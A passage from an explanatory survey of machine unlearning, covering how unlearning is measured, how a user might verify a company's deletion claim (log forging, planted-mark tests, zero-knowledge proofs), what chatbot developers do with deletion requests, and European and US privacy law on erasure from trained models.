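| Membership inference (loss) | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
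| Unlearning Depth Score | – | – | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The Unlearning Depth Score came first on both criteria. Extraction strength did well in both studies, and it needs neither a retrained model nor access to the model's internals. CKA, the measure of representational similarity from the aeroplane experiments, came last by a wide margin.

The robustness grades are less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. For robustness to lower precision, Dorna and colleagues gave the loss-based membership score a grade of 0.48, while Lee and colleagues gave it 0.94. The new formula penalizes increases less, but on the same models it could raise an average of 0.48 to at most 0.65. The rest of the difference must come from something else, such as the choice of unlearned models.

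The score can't exceed 1, so it can't detect a model that has forgotten too much. It also treats information as erased if the original model's later layers can't decode it. A method that left a fact in the network in scrambled form could therefore score well, even if a little further training would unscramble it. Most importantly, the score requires a retrained model, so it works well for comparing methods on a test bed but not for checking a deletion from a large pretrained model.

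### Where the model changed

TRIAGE, which Ataee and Triantafillou published in September 2026, needs only the models from before and after unlearning. It measures whether unlearning changed the model mainly around the deleted topic or more widely, but not whether the knowledge is gone.

For a given body of text $C$, they calculate how sensitive the loss is to each weight $\theta_i$,

$$F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2,$$

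and then how far the whole list of sensitivities moves during unlearning, as a percentage of its original length. They do this for three kinds of text: the material to be forgotten, material from the same field that the model should keep, and general text from Wikipedia. An ideal method would produce a large shift on the first and small shifts on the other two.

None of the 12 methods tested came close to this on Llama-3.1-8B and WMDP. Three barely changed the model. Four, including gradient ascent, changed it roughly as much on Wikipedia text as on the target topic, or more, and also ruined its general performance. Another four changed it little on Wikipedia text, but more on the neighbouring material than on the target. DPO was the most extreme of these, with a change of 17.8% on the neighbouring material and 7.6% on the target. Only RMU changed the model more on the target than on the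 neighbouring material (7.05% against 6.04%), and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The results also depend on the model. RMU did almost nothing to Qwen3-32B, and it changed Zephyr-7B most on the neighbouring material.

Ataee and Triantafillou also trained 11 of the unlearned models a little further to see how much accuracy they regained on WMDP. The three that had barely changed gained almost nothing, since they had lost almost nothing. The five that had changed without collapsing gained between 6 and 30 percentage points, and the three that had collapsed gained about one point at most. Resistance to relearning is therefore poor evidence of successful removal on its own, because collapsed models show it too. The gains also can't be split into recovered and newly learned knowledge, because no one has a version of Llama that never learned the hazardous material.

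On TOFU and on MUSE's news articles, by contrast, most runs produced almost no shift. This could be correct, since removing data can require very little change, or the method could equally have done nothing. TRIAGE can't distinguish the two cases. Either way, the lack of shift is a reason to doubt that a method's results on planted facts will carry over to knowledge from pretraining.

It is also unclear what a shift on neighbouring material means for users. DPO produced a large shift, but accuracy on related subjects fell by only 6.6%. Across the 12 methods, selectivity measured inside the model had practically no correlation with selectivity measured from its answers. The internal measure may be detecting damage that the questions don't reveal, or harmless changes. Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge that no one knows where in a network a piece of knowledge is stored, so there is nothing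 to check the measure against.

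## Checking a deletion claim when the model's owner is not trusted

Every test and certificate so far assumes that the model's owner ran the unlearning procedure they claimed to run. Someone who asks a company to delete their photos can't be sure of this, so they need to know both whether the procedure removes the photos' influence and whether the company ran it. Retraining from scratch without the photos removes their influence by definition, but a company can claim to have retrained and keep using the old model.

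The company has reasons to cheat, since retraining costs money and a model trained on less data may be worse. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of unlearning verification, describes the honesty of companies that offer unlearning as often questionable. An audit like the one by Sarmasarkar and colleagues can't show whether the company cheated, because it relies on the owner to train and unlearn many models on request.

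### The forging argument

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the new model's weights, the obvious evidence to ask for, can't prove forgetting.

1. Two different batches of training data can change the weights in almost the same way.
2. An owner can therefore take the record of a training run, replace every batch that contained the deleted photo with one that didn't, and leave the weights as they are.
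3. So training can reach the same weights with or without the photo.
4. So nobody can prove from the weights alone that a model has forgotten the photo.
5. An owner can only prove that they ran a particular procedure, and only if outsiders can check it.

A small example confirms the first premise. Suppose a linear model has two weights, both equal to 1, and is trained to reduce half the squared error. For a record with features (1, 2) and label 0, the model predicts 3, so the error is 3 and the gradient is 3 × (1, 2) = (3, 6). For a record with features (2, 4) and label 4.5, the model predicts 6, so the error is 1.5 and the gradient is 1.5 × (2, 4), again (3, 6). One gradient step on either record therefore changes the weights identically.

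Large batches make substitution easier because each update uses the average gradient of the batch. If the gradients of single examples have mean μ and total variance $s^2$, the average $\bar g$ over a batch of $b$ random examples satisfies

$$\Pr\big[\lVert \bar g - \mu\rVert \ge r\big] \;\le\; \frac{s^2}{b\,r^2}$$

for any distance $r$. As $b$ grows, nearly all batches give nearly the same update, so almost any batch can stand in for any other. Thudi and colleagues compare the model to a Lego castle built with bricks borrowed from friends. If one friend wants a brick back and another has lent an identical one that is still unused, the builder can hand over the spare and leave the castle alone.

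The record in the second step is a log of the training run, containing the weights at each training step and the batch used to produce the next weights. Hengrui Jia and colleagues had proposed such logs earlier in 2021 to show that someone had trained a model and not stolen it. A checker repeats each training step and accepts the log if the results are within some tolerance of the recorded weights. The tolerance is usually necessary because the same calculation on a graphics processor can give slightly different results each time. A thief who has only the final weights would have to invent the whole log, but an owner already has a genuine one and needs to change only the steps that used the deleted photo.

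Thudi and colleagues tried this on LeNet5, a small network, and the MNIST handwritten digits. To replace a training step that had used a chosen image, they drew random batches without that image and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance between the two sets of weights was around $10^{-6}$. When they drew replacements from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images, the distance was still below $10^{-4}$. They concede that a stricter check might catch forgeries of this quality.

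The argument defeats any definition on which a model has forgotten if retraining could have produced its weights. It is weaker against the standard definition, which compares probability distributions. Thudi and colleagues extend the argument to distributions, but only by letting the owner choose batches with specially adjusted probabilities, which ordinary retraining doesn't do. They accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees, but object that users also need evidence that the owner ran one, and nobody can get that evidence by inspecting the weights.

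### Exact recomputation, ordinary error and rare substitutes

Teodora Baluta and colleagues accepted that two batches can have nearly the same effect, but replied in 2023 that a checker doesn't have to tolerate any difference. According to *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024), Baluta's group argued that computer arithmetic is deterministic, so a checker with the original random seed, software and hardware should get exactly the recorded weights, and any difference is a sign of foul play. They also proved that the existing forging methods can't bring the difference to zero.

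Suliman and colleagues consider zero tolerance unrealistic, because the checker may not have the original hardware. They instead measured the error that arises when everyone is honest. They trained four networks, with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights, and recomputed the logged steps ten times. At standard precision, the largest errors were between about $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-6}$. When a forger had to replace a whole batch, the forging error was at least 10,000 times larger than these errors. Thudi and colleagues achieved a forging error of $10^{-6}$, which is still about 100 times the error from honest recomputation for the same kind of network, dataset and batch size, if the checker uses the same model of graphics card as the owner.

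Replacing a single example in a batch gave less consistent results, with errors from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the ordinary level, depending on the example and the stage of training. An example that the model already classifies confidently has a tiny gradient, so swapping it for another such example changes little. But a typical training run uses every photo once per epoch, so a forger must also replace the example early in training, when gradients are large and good substitutes are hard to find. However, with bfloat16, a low-precision number format, the error from forging one example was sometimes no larger than the ordinary error.

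The checker must therefore choose a tolerance. Suppose the checker measures errors of $10^{-8}$ on an RTX 4090 graphics card and sets the limit there. An honest owner who trained on a Tesla V100 could fail, because Suliman and colleagues found differences of up to $10^{-6}$ between the two cards. Raising the limit a hundredfold would let the honest owner pass, but it would also let forgeries with larger errors pass. Deterministic settings brought the error to exactly zero on identical hardware, as Baluta and colleagues had said, but not between different cards.

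A better forging method could also change this conclusion. Suliman and colleagues prove that, for some networks, infinitely many different batches have exactly the same gradient if pixels can take any value. Real image files only allow whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the researchers know of no efficient way to find a substitute batch within this limit. They conjecture that the task may be computationally infeasible, but they haven't proved it.

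Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare suitable substitutes are. In the linear model above, every exact substitute for the record (1, 2) has features that are a multiple of (1, 2), so the substitutes form thin curves in the space of all possible records. If the model also has a constant term, the only exact substitute is the original record. Allowing a small gradient error τ thickens the curves slightly. For a broad class of models, the volume of possible substitutes shrinks at least as fast as

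$$\tau^{(d-r)/2},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the data and $r$ is roughly the number of directions in which an example can change with little effect on the gradient. With $d = 10$ and $r = 2$, a tolerance ten times smaller reduces the bound by a factor of 10,000.

A forger who samples at random is therefore very unlikely to find a close substitute. A forger who solves the equations can still construct one, but Dixit and colleagues expect it to look unusual enough for a statistical test to detect. That is plausible for invented data, but less reassuring if the retain set contains a second photo of the same cat taken a moment later, which could be a good substitute and would look normal.

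The replies mainly weaken the second step of the forging argument, that an owner can rewrite a log without being caught. With current methods, a careful checker will usually notice the change. But the conclusion about weights still holds, because each reply relies on a checker who has more than the weights. Baluta's and Suliman's checkers recompute the full log, and Dixit's inspects the training data. This supports the last step of the argument, that the evidence has to come from the procedure.

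Such a check takes about as much computation as the retraining did, though, because it repeats every step. It also requires showing the checker everyone else's data. Thudi and colleagues suggest that a regulator whom users trust could verify the deletion for them.

### Planting a mark in the data

Users can run a simpler test without a log if they prepare their data in advance. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposed a scheme that uses backdoors, which are hidden patterns that make a model give a particular answer. The scheme later became known as Athena.

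1. Before uploading any photos, the user picks a secret pattern, such as four particular pixels at full brightness, and a secret target label, such as "frog".
2. The user adds the pattern to some of their photos and labels those photos "frog", whatever they show.
3. Once the company has trained its model, the user checks that the mark works, meaning that the model usually answers "frog" to other photos with the pattern.
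4. The user requests deletion, sends the model $n$ marked photos and counts the "frog" answers.

If the company deleted the data, each marked photo gets the target label with a low probability $q$, because the model sometimes predicts "frog" by mistake. If the company didn't delete it, the probability is a much higher $p$. The user can estimate $p$ from the check in step 3, and $q$ by testing photos marked with a pattern the model has never seen.

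Suppose $q$ is 10%, $p$ is 80% and the user sends five marked photos. The user has to decide how many "frog" answers justify an accusation.

| Accuse the company after at least | Chance of accusing an honest company | Chance of missing a dishonest one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 "frog" answers | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 "frog" answers | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 "frog" answers | 0.05% | 26.3% |

With only five photos, reducing one kind of error increases the other, but sending more photos reduces both. In a test on CIFAR-10, 5% of users marked half of their photos, which gave a $p$ of 95.7% and a $q$ of 7.8%. With 30 queries and a 0.1% risk of a false accusation, the calculated chance of missing a dishonest company was about $4 \times 10^{-24}$. The marks lowered the model's accuracy on normal photos only from 91.0% to 90.5%.

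Sommer and colleagues also simulated a company that tries to remove backdoors with a standard defence. The defence lowered $p$ to 75.9%, but the chance of failing to catch the company was still only about one in seven million. The formula behind these small probabilities uses average rates and treats the 30 answers as independent, so the test may work less well for some users.

The scheme works only if the company doesn't know who is asking. Otherwise it could answer that user with a separate model that excludes their data. The test covers only the model that the user queries, not stored copies of the photos or other models. The user also has to plant the mark before training, so the method can't help someone whose photos a company collected from the web years ago. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) raises this last objection to verification schemes in general, and adds that most of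 them cover only a small set of examples chosen in advance.

A mark that still works after the deletion is strong evidence against the company, but if it no longer works, the company may have deleted the data, or it may have suppressed the mark and kept the rest. *Really Unlearned?* (2024) describes ways for a dishonest company to get past existing checks by fine-tuning the model. It proposes a test in which the user asks for the deletion of "trigger" examples, then queries the model about a different "reaction" example, whose answer depends on whether the triggers were in the training data. A company that only tampers with the model's answers on the deleted examples should fail this test.

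### Why researchers call verification fragile

*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents two dishonest procedures. The first passes both a planted-mark test and a check that recomputes the log. The second takes less computation but passes only a lenient check of the log.

In the first, the owner retrains without the deleted data, but picks the retained examples in each batch to imitate the deleted data. The log passes even a zero-tolerance check because every recorded step took place. The mark stops working because the new model never trained on the marked photos. In the second, the owner edits the old log and keeps a model close to the original. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. An F1 score of 100 means the model classifies the deleted photos perfectly.

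| Procedure | Chance of passing the planted-mark test | F1 score on deleted photos |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | about $5 \times 10^{-20}$ | 100.0 |
| Honest retraining | 99.8% | 83.6 |
| Retraining with chosen batches | 99.7% | 82.4 to 83.8 |
| Edited log | about $3 \times 10^{-16}$ | 100.0 |

The edited log retains the benefit of the deleted photos, but a checker can detect this from the planted marks. Most of the log's steps were also off by up to 0.001, at least 1,000 times the ordinary error that Suliman and colleagues measured at standard precision. A checker who knew what errors to expect would reject the log.

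Retraining with chosen batches defeats both checks, but on CIFAR-10 the owner gains almost nothing. The method takes slightly longer than honest retraining, and the resulting model does about as well on the deleted photos as an honestly retrained one. The MNIST results showed some sign of retained information, with one version scoring 98.2 on the deleted images, compared with 96.4 for honest retraining and 99.5 for the original model. Zhang and colleagues also report better accuracy when the deletions leave the classes unbalanced, but those results varied so much between runs that the benefit is uncertain.

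The word "fragile" is accurate in that passing both checks doesn't prove the owner retrained in the ordinary way. The experiments are much weaker evidence that a company could save money or keep much of the deleted data's value without getting caught.

### Proving that the computation ran

Cryptography can be used to check a training run without seeing the data. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that someone carried out a computation correctly while revealing nothing else about its inputs. Earlier researchers had applied such proofs, as well as secure hardware, to unlearning. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds protection against forging. The system can handle requests to delete whole examples.

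1. The owner publishes a *commitment* to the training data. This works like a sealed envelope: it hides the data, but the owner can't change the contents later.
2. When a deletion request arrives, the owner makes a list with one bit $b_i$ per example, 0 for deleted and 1 for retained, and commits to that too. The users who supplied the data check and sign the commitment.
3. The owner retrains the model, multiplying each example's contribution to the gradient by its bit.
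4. The owner publishes a commitment to the new model and a proof that it is the result of this computation on the committed data.

For linear regression, the gradient for weight $w_j$ in the third step is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i b_i}\sum_i b_i\,x_{ij}\,(\hat y_i - y_i),$$

where $x_{ij}$ is feature $j$ of example $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the model's prediction and $y_i$ is the label. A deleted example contributes nothing because its bit is zero. Each new list also keeps all the zeros from the previous one, so the owner can't quietly bring a deleted example back in a later round.

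A proof of this kind would not by itself stop an owner from choosing the batches, since retraining on chosen batches is still real retraining. Wang and colleagues therefore pick the batches with a *verifiable random function*, which produces random-looking numbers and a proof that the owner didn't choose them. With 1,024 examples, one deletion and batches of ten, an owner who picks freely has about $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ possible batches to search for a good imitation. With verifiable randomness, the owner gets only about 103 batches per epoch and can't influence what is in them.

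Near-copies of the deleted example are harder to deal with, because even random batches will include them. The system can require a proof that flags any retained example whose gradient is too close to the deleted one's. Wang and colleagues leave open what should happen next, since the flagged example may belong to someone who wants it to stay. Keeping it is correct for data removal, because a model retrained without the deleted example would still learn from the near-copy.

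The reported costs are for a single training step on 50 examples, on an ordinary desktop processor.

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Proving a step of linear regression with 4 features | 0.37 seconds |
| Proving a step of a network with 4 inputs, 4 hidden units and 4 outputs | 0.94 seconds |
| Proving the check for near-copies | 0.62 seconds |
| Checking any of these proofs | 0.2 seconds |
| Initial setup | 8.9 seconds |

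Each proof is 192 bytes long. The size and the checking time stay the same however many steps the proof covers, so a user could check a long training run on a laptop. But the owner's work grows in proportion to the number of steps. Thirty epochs on 50,000 examples, in batches of 50, would be 30,000 steps. At 0.94 seconds per step, the proof would take nearly eight hours for a network with a few dozen weights. The small CIFAR-10 network that Koloskova and colleagues used had 20,000 weights, and large language models have billions. Someone the users trust also has to run the initial setup.

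Even a perfect proof of execution establishes only that the owner ran the stated algorithm on the committed data. It doesn't show that the owner uses the new model to answer customers, or that the owner has destroyed the old one. Zhang and colleagues assume that a checker can confirm that the model in the log is the one in use.

A proof that a company ran an unlearning algorithm correctly does not show that the algorithm forgets. Sarmasarkar and colleagues found strong traces of the deleted photos after gradient ascent on CIFAR-100, and a proof that the company had run gradient ascent on the forget set exactly as described would not remove them. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by covering only exact retraining, and leave approximate unlearning to future work.

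Combining a proof of execution with a certified method would address both whether the method is sound and whether the owner ran it honestly. The proof would also have to cover how the random noise was drawn, because certificates like those of Guo and colleagues and Koloskova and colleagues hold only if the noise comes from the right distribution. An owner free to choose the noise could pick values that leave the model almost unchanged, then claim they were drawn by chance.

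## Why deployed systems rely on experiments

A company could answer a deletion request by using a certified unlearning method and providing a cryptographic proof that it ran the method honestly. No major chatbot developer has published evidence of doing this, and there is little sign that these companies unlearn data in other ways either. They mostly delete stored records, leave the data out of later training and try to stop the chatbot from repeating it. When a company or regulator wants to know whether the model still reveals the information, it uses experiments to find out.

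### What companies do with a deletion request

When a user deletes a chat with Claude, Anthropic removes it from the chat history immediately and from back-end storage within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Anthropic also excludes the chat from future training. But if the user had allowed training on their chats, the data stays in models already trained on it and in training runs already under way.

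A chatbot's training data can also include information about people who have never used it, because developers collect text from public websites. Anthropic doesn't link this text to specific people, which limits its ability to find one person's data. Someone who objects to one of Claude's answers can send Anthropic the prompt, a screenshot or the relevant web addresses, and it considers each case separately. Anthropic says in its training notice that it may use the same material again for newer models. How long it keeps personal data depends partly on how long the models trained on that data stay in service.

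OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes an erasure request as a request to stop certain information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI weighs the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. It doesn't explain how it blocks the information when it grants a request. OpenAI also tries to remove personal identifiers from its training sets and trains its models to decline requests for private details such as home addresses.

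Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, people can object to the use of their data or ask for a correction to what Gemini says about them. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years after the user deletes it. Mistral's *How can I exercise my GDPR rights?* offers deletion of the account and stored data and a separate opt-out from training, but it doesn't mention models that have already been trained.

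The help pages from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral don't describe removing a person's data from a model's weights, with or without a certificate, or testing whether a particular removal worked. The companies may do more than they publish, but outside experts doubt it. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarises a July 2025 meeting that the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum hosted between regulators and four academic researchers. The experts agreed that exact and approximate unlearning were still mainly research topics and that developers did not routinely deploy them. Most developers instead used filters, which check a user's prompt before it reaches the model or the model's answer before the user sees it.

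A filter leaves the weights as they are. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter, and others may find a prompt that gets past it.

Companies effectively retrain whenever they train a new model from scratch. If they have first removed every copy of someone's data, the deletion is exact, though late. This doesn't work if they build the new model by updating the old one, which one expert at the roundtable expected to become more common. Training the new model on text that the old one wrote could also pass on some of what the old model learned.

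### Why certificates haven't caught on

The assumptions behind certificates are the best-known explanation for why deployed systems rely on experiments, but they can't fully explain it. Large models don't meet some of these assumptions, such as a convex loss, which rules out the Newton step. However, the noisy fine-tuning of Koloskova and colleagues assumes nothing about the shape of the loss, and sharding is exact for any kind of model, so a developer who wanted a guarantee could get one.

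The loss of accuracy is a better reason. The total noise grows with the number of weights, and it ruined even a small image transformer in tests by Dolgova and Stich. However, large models can work with some noise. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, trained with differential privacy. Its guarantee has an ε of 2 for any sequence of 1,024 tokens, so an attacker starting from even odds could correctly tell whether a given sequence was in the training data at most about 88% of the time. Google could therefore delete a sequence from its records and keep the same guarantee without changing the weights.

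Training VaultGemma with a formal guarantee greatly reduced its performance, which Google put at about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier. Even so, if ten training sequences contain somebody's address, their combined ε is 20, which offers no practical protection. VaultGemma shows that a developer can give a formal guarantee for a model of this size, but a company selling a chatbot has a strong commercial reason not to accept that loss of performance.

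Existing models also weren't set up for cheap exact deletion. The experts at the roundtable suggested saving a checkpoint before introducing data that might have to go, so that the company could restart from there. Engineers already save checkpoints for other reasons, such as recovering from a crash, as Nee, in *Privacy engineering for AI machine learning*, points out. But a checkpoint saves much work only if the unwanted data came late. If $k$ documents mention a person and training makes one pass through the data in random order, the first of those documents appears, on average, after a fraction

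$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

of the run. With one document, the company would have to repeat half the training on average. With nine, it would have to repeat 90%, and a batch of requests covering 99 documents would leave almost nothing to save.

For future models, developers could put all the data that people might want removed into the last 5% of training, so that a deletion would never require repeating more than that 5%. The experts similarly proposed training a base model on safe material and adding the riskier data by fine-tuning. This would suit user chats, which arrive separately from other training data, but would be much harder for names and addresses scattered across billions of web pages.

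A certificate covers a list of examples, but many deletion requests don't come with one. Gray and Smith note that people write the same address in many ways, so even finding every copy in the web pages is difficult. A model can also infer information that no document states. If one document says that Lucy is going to John's house on Saturday and another says that John lives in Washington, a model can infer that Lucy will be in Washington that day. Searching for documents that state her location would find nothing to delete.

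But sometimes there is an exact list of the examples to forget. Anthropic knows which chats a user has deleted, and a record label knows which songs are in its catalogue. Even then, the usual promise covers only future training. *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026) quotes Chris Castle of the website MusicTechPolicy, who warns musicians that such a promise doesn't prove an existing model has forgotten their work. The difficulty of listing examples therefore explains the lack of certificates much better for web data than for chats or licensed music, where cost and accuracy seem to matter more.

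These problems don't prevent a developer from unlearning without a certificate. The roundtable experts said few do so because information in a model is so tangled together that removing some of it can damage the rest. For example, unlearning facts about biological weapons may make a model worse at other science, or even at writing essays. A filter avoids that damage because it doesn't change the model.

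Experiments are more practical than formal certificates because anyone with access to a finished model can test it, however it was trained. A tester can ask a chatbot for someone's phone number without knowing the shape of its loss function, and can test a filtered system as easily as an unlearned one. However, tests that anyone can run are seldom strong.

### A strong test costs more than retraining

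The per-example attacks in the image experiments need many reference models trained without the deleted data. If one training run costs £10 million, a test that uses 100 of these models would cost £1 billion for the reference models alone, and the developer could meet the deletion request by deploying the first one.

Testing still takes more compute than retraining when requests share the reference models. If each of the 100 models trains on a random half of the data, about 50 will have trained without any given example, so the same set can help test 1,000 different requests. That works out to a tenth of a training run per request. But the company could also handle all 1,000 requests by retraining once without any of the data they cover, which takes a thousandth of a run per request. Testing therefore takes 100 times as much compute, not counting the unlearning runs.

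A company that wants to save money on retraining will use tests that need no reference models. It can ask the model direct questions, rephrase them, check whether the model completes a deleted passage, and run a simple membership attack. These tests can catch bad failures. If a chatbot recites someone's address, for example, the address has clearly not been removed. Passing the tests is much weaker evidence that the data is gone, especially since questions sent through the finished product may test only its filter.

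Researchers could avoid repeating the full test for every request by testing a method thoroughly on small models and then trusting it on large ones. If training a small model costs a thousandth as much as training a full-size one, 100 small reference models cost £1 million, a tenth of the cost of a single full-size run. A failure on the small models would be a good reason to reject the method. In differential privacy, Tramèr and colleagues used a small model trained on handwritten digits to show that a privacy guarantee was wrong, and the coding error they found would have mattered for a model of any size.

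A successful result is harder to trust because the same method can affect different models differently. Gradient ascent left strong traces in the small image network that Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested, but very few in their Shakespeare model. In experiments by Ataee and Triantafillou, the unlearning method RMU noticeably changed one large model but barely changed another. A smaller model may also have memorised too little to show whether a method can remove the long passages that large models can reproduce from some books.

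These comparisons change the data or the type of model as well as its size, so they don't show that size is the problem. A better experiment would keep the data and method the same and run the strong test on models of perhaps 100 million, 300 million and one billion weights. If the trace stayed equally faint, we would have some reason to expect the same at ten billion. If it grew with each increase in size, the small-model result would be weak evidence about larger models.

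Even good evidence that the method works wouldn't show that the company ran it correctly on the full-size model. A wrong setting or a missing batch of documents could spoil one deletion without affecting the earlier tests. The tests that need little compute can help catch obvious mistakes, as long as nobody presents them as a repeat of the strong test.

### What European law requires

The law doesn't require a particular ε, so developers have less reason to provide certificates. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when a company has used it unlawfully. The article sets no numerical standard for forgetting and doesn't mention trained models.

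Whether the right reaches a model depends on whether the model itself contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, addressed this in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024). It rejected the view that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. For a regulator to accept that a model is anonymous, two risks must be insignificant for every person in the training data:

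- that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain it by querying the model, on purpose or by accident.

Regulators have to consider all the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use, so they may expect tougher testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can access.

This standard sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", but it is demanding because it covers "every person". A company can't meet it by reporting that an attack does little better than chance on average, since a few people may still be fully exposed.

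A certificate would suit this standard quite well because it limits the risk for every example it covers. Suppose a model retrained without someone's records would reveal their phone number with a probability of one in a billion. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the unlearned model could reveal it with a probability of at most 2.7 in a billion. Increasing δ, the allowance for exceptions, to just 0.00001 would raise that limit to about one in 100,000. The EDPB also names differential privacy as an important technique for regulators to look for. Companies don't have to provide certificates because the law doesn't specify an ε, but a certificate could still be useful as legal evidence.

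Formal certificates would still not prove anonymity by themselves, because the legal test concerns what somebody can find out about a person, while the standard definition of unlearning concerns the influence of particular examples. If a person's phone number also appears on other people's web pages, even a retrained model might reveal it, and an unlearned model could do the same and still satisfy the certificate. Conversely, an ordinary cat photo can slightly affect a model's weights without revealing anything about its owner.

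In line with the research on failed attacks, the board concludes that passing tests that cover well-known, state-of-the-art attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks. It says companies should document who tested the model, when, how and with what results, along with measures of the risk of identifying someone. If a regulator can't confirm from these records that the safeguards work, it may find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

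The board also mentions unlearning among the measures companies can take beyond their legal duties. For example, people could report prompts that make a model repeat their data, so that the company can reproduce the problem and assess ways of removing it. When a company has broken the law, regulators can go further and order it to erase part of the dataset or, if that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model itself. They may consider the harm, the cost and whether the company could fix the problem by retraining.

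### What changed in 2026

In January, the French data protection authority, CNIL, gave more practical advice in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026). It considers retraining the most effective response. If retraining would be disproportionate, a company can filter the system's outputs instead, as long as it demonstrates that people can't get around the filter. An earlier version, *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024), recommended retraining without offering filters as an alternative.

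The CNIL gives two examples of how to decide whether a company must act. In the first, a public figure asks to be removed from a large language model that correctly describes the work of people in public life. The company can in principle refuse, because retraining would be very expensive. In the second, an insurance model reveals how much money someone received for a claim, and the company must in principle offer a solution.

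Filters can create a privacy risk of their own. If a chatbot answers questions about most people but refuses to discuss one person, an outsider can guess that this person asked for deletion. The CNIL therefore prefers filters that apply general rules against revealing personal data over filters that block a list of names.

Companies normally have a month to respond to a request, or up to three if it is complex. The CNIL allows them to retrain periodically and handle many requests together, using filters until the next retraining. But it warns that as unlearning improves, companies may have to carry out requests they can refuse today.

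European regulators have also been checking how organisations handle erasure. In February, the EDPB (2026) reported on 764 organisations, some of which had anonymised data inadequately instead of deleting it. The review suggests that regulators won't simply accept a company's word that data has been anonymised, though it wasn't specifically about AI models.

On 7 July, the European Data Protection Board published its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) for consultation. According to *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a post on the privacy law blog Privacy World, the draft acknowledges that companies can't easily make a model unlearn something today, but some of its requirements don't take this into account.

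The other draft is the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same dataset could be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each could realistically do with it. Once final, the guidelines will replace the 2014 opinion on anonymisation, which the board's 2024 advice on AI models tells regulators to consult. If regulators apply the same approach to models, a company's claim that its model is anonymous may depend even more on who can obtain the weights.

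### Deleting models in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission has sometimes ordered companies to delete entire models. In 2021, it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models developed using customers' photos. In 2022, it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any algorithms derived from data the company had collected from children without their parents' permission. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement.

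Destroying a model removes the need to test whether it has forgotten something, although somebody still has to check that no copies remain. These orders, however, punished companies for obtaining or using data unlawfully, so they don't establish what a company must do when one person asks for deletion. Destroying a chatbot that millions of people use would be an extreme response to a single request. In the 2026 law review article *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad argue that regulators should match the remedy to the harm, with options ranging from targeted unlearning to deleting the model.

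California gives consumers the right to ask a business to delete personal information it has collected from them. Since 2025, the state's privacy law has recognised that personal information can exist in AI systems that can output it, which strengthens the case for applying the right to models. The law sets no technical test for whether a model has forgotten. It also excludes much publicly available information, so it may not help people whose data came from public websites.

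In August 2026, California also began requiring data brokers, which buy and sell personal data, to process deletion requests that residents submit through a single state platform. This makes it much easier to remove records from brokers and may keep some of that data out of future training sets, but it doesn't require anyone to change an existing model.

### Is documented testing enough?

In *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft, argues that a company can usually comply with an erasure request without changing the model. Kota says that privacy teams delete the source data and exclude it from future training, steps they can guarantee and audit, whereas unlearning isn't yet reliable or verifiable enough. Retraining for one person would do little for their privacy if the original training was lawful, the request concerns only that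 person, and tests show that the model isn't memorising or leaking data. If any of these conditions fails, the company should consider retraining at its next planned update.

If a model trained with someone's records behaves almost exactly like one trained without them, spending millions of pounds to replace it would achieve very little. This is probably true for most people in a huge dataset. Regulators also allow companies to consider cost.

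The third condition is the weak point. Kota argues that one person's influence is diluted across billions of weights, but memorisation is too uneven for a company to assume that its model hasn't memorised a particular person's data. The company would have to test that data with a strong attack, which requires many retrained models. The argument for avoiding retraining therefore depends on tests that are weak without retraining. Kota acknowledges that no enforcement case has tested this position.

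A. Feder Cooper and colleagues raise a different objection in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024). They argue that people often conflate removing data from a model with suppressing its outputs, though neither guarantees the other. Gray and Smith report the same distinction from the roundtable, which Cooper attended. If the complaint is that a company trained on someone's work, blocking the output doesn't undo the training. Retraining doesn't necessarily prevent the output either, because a model trained only on uncopyrighted images may still be able to draw a copyrighted character.

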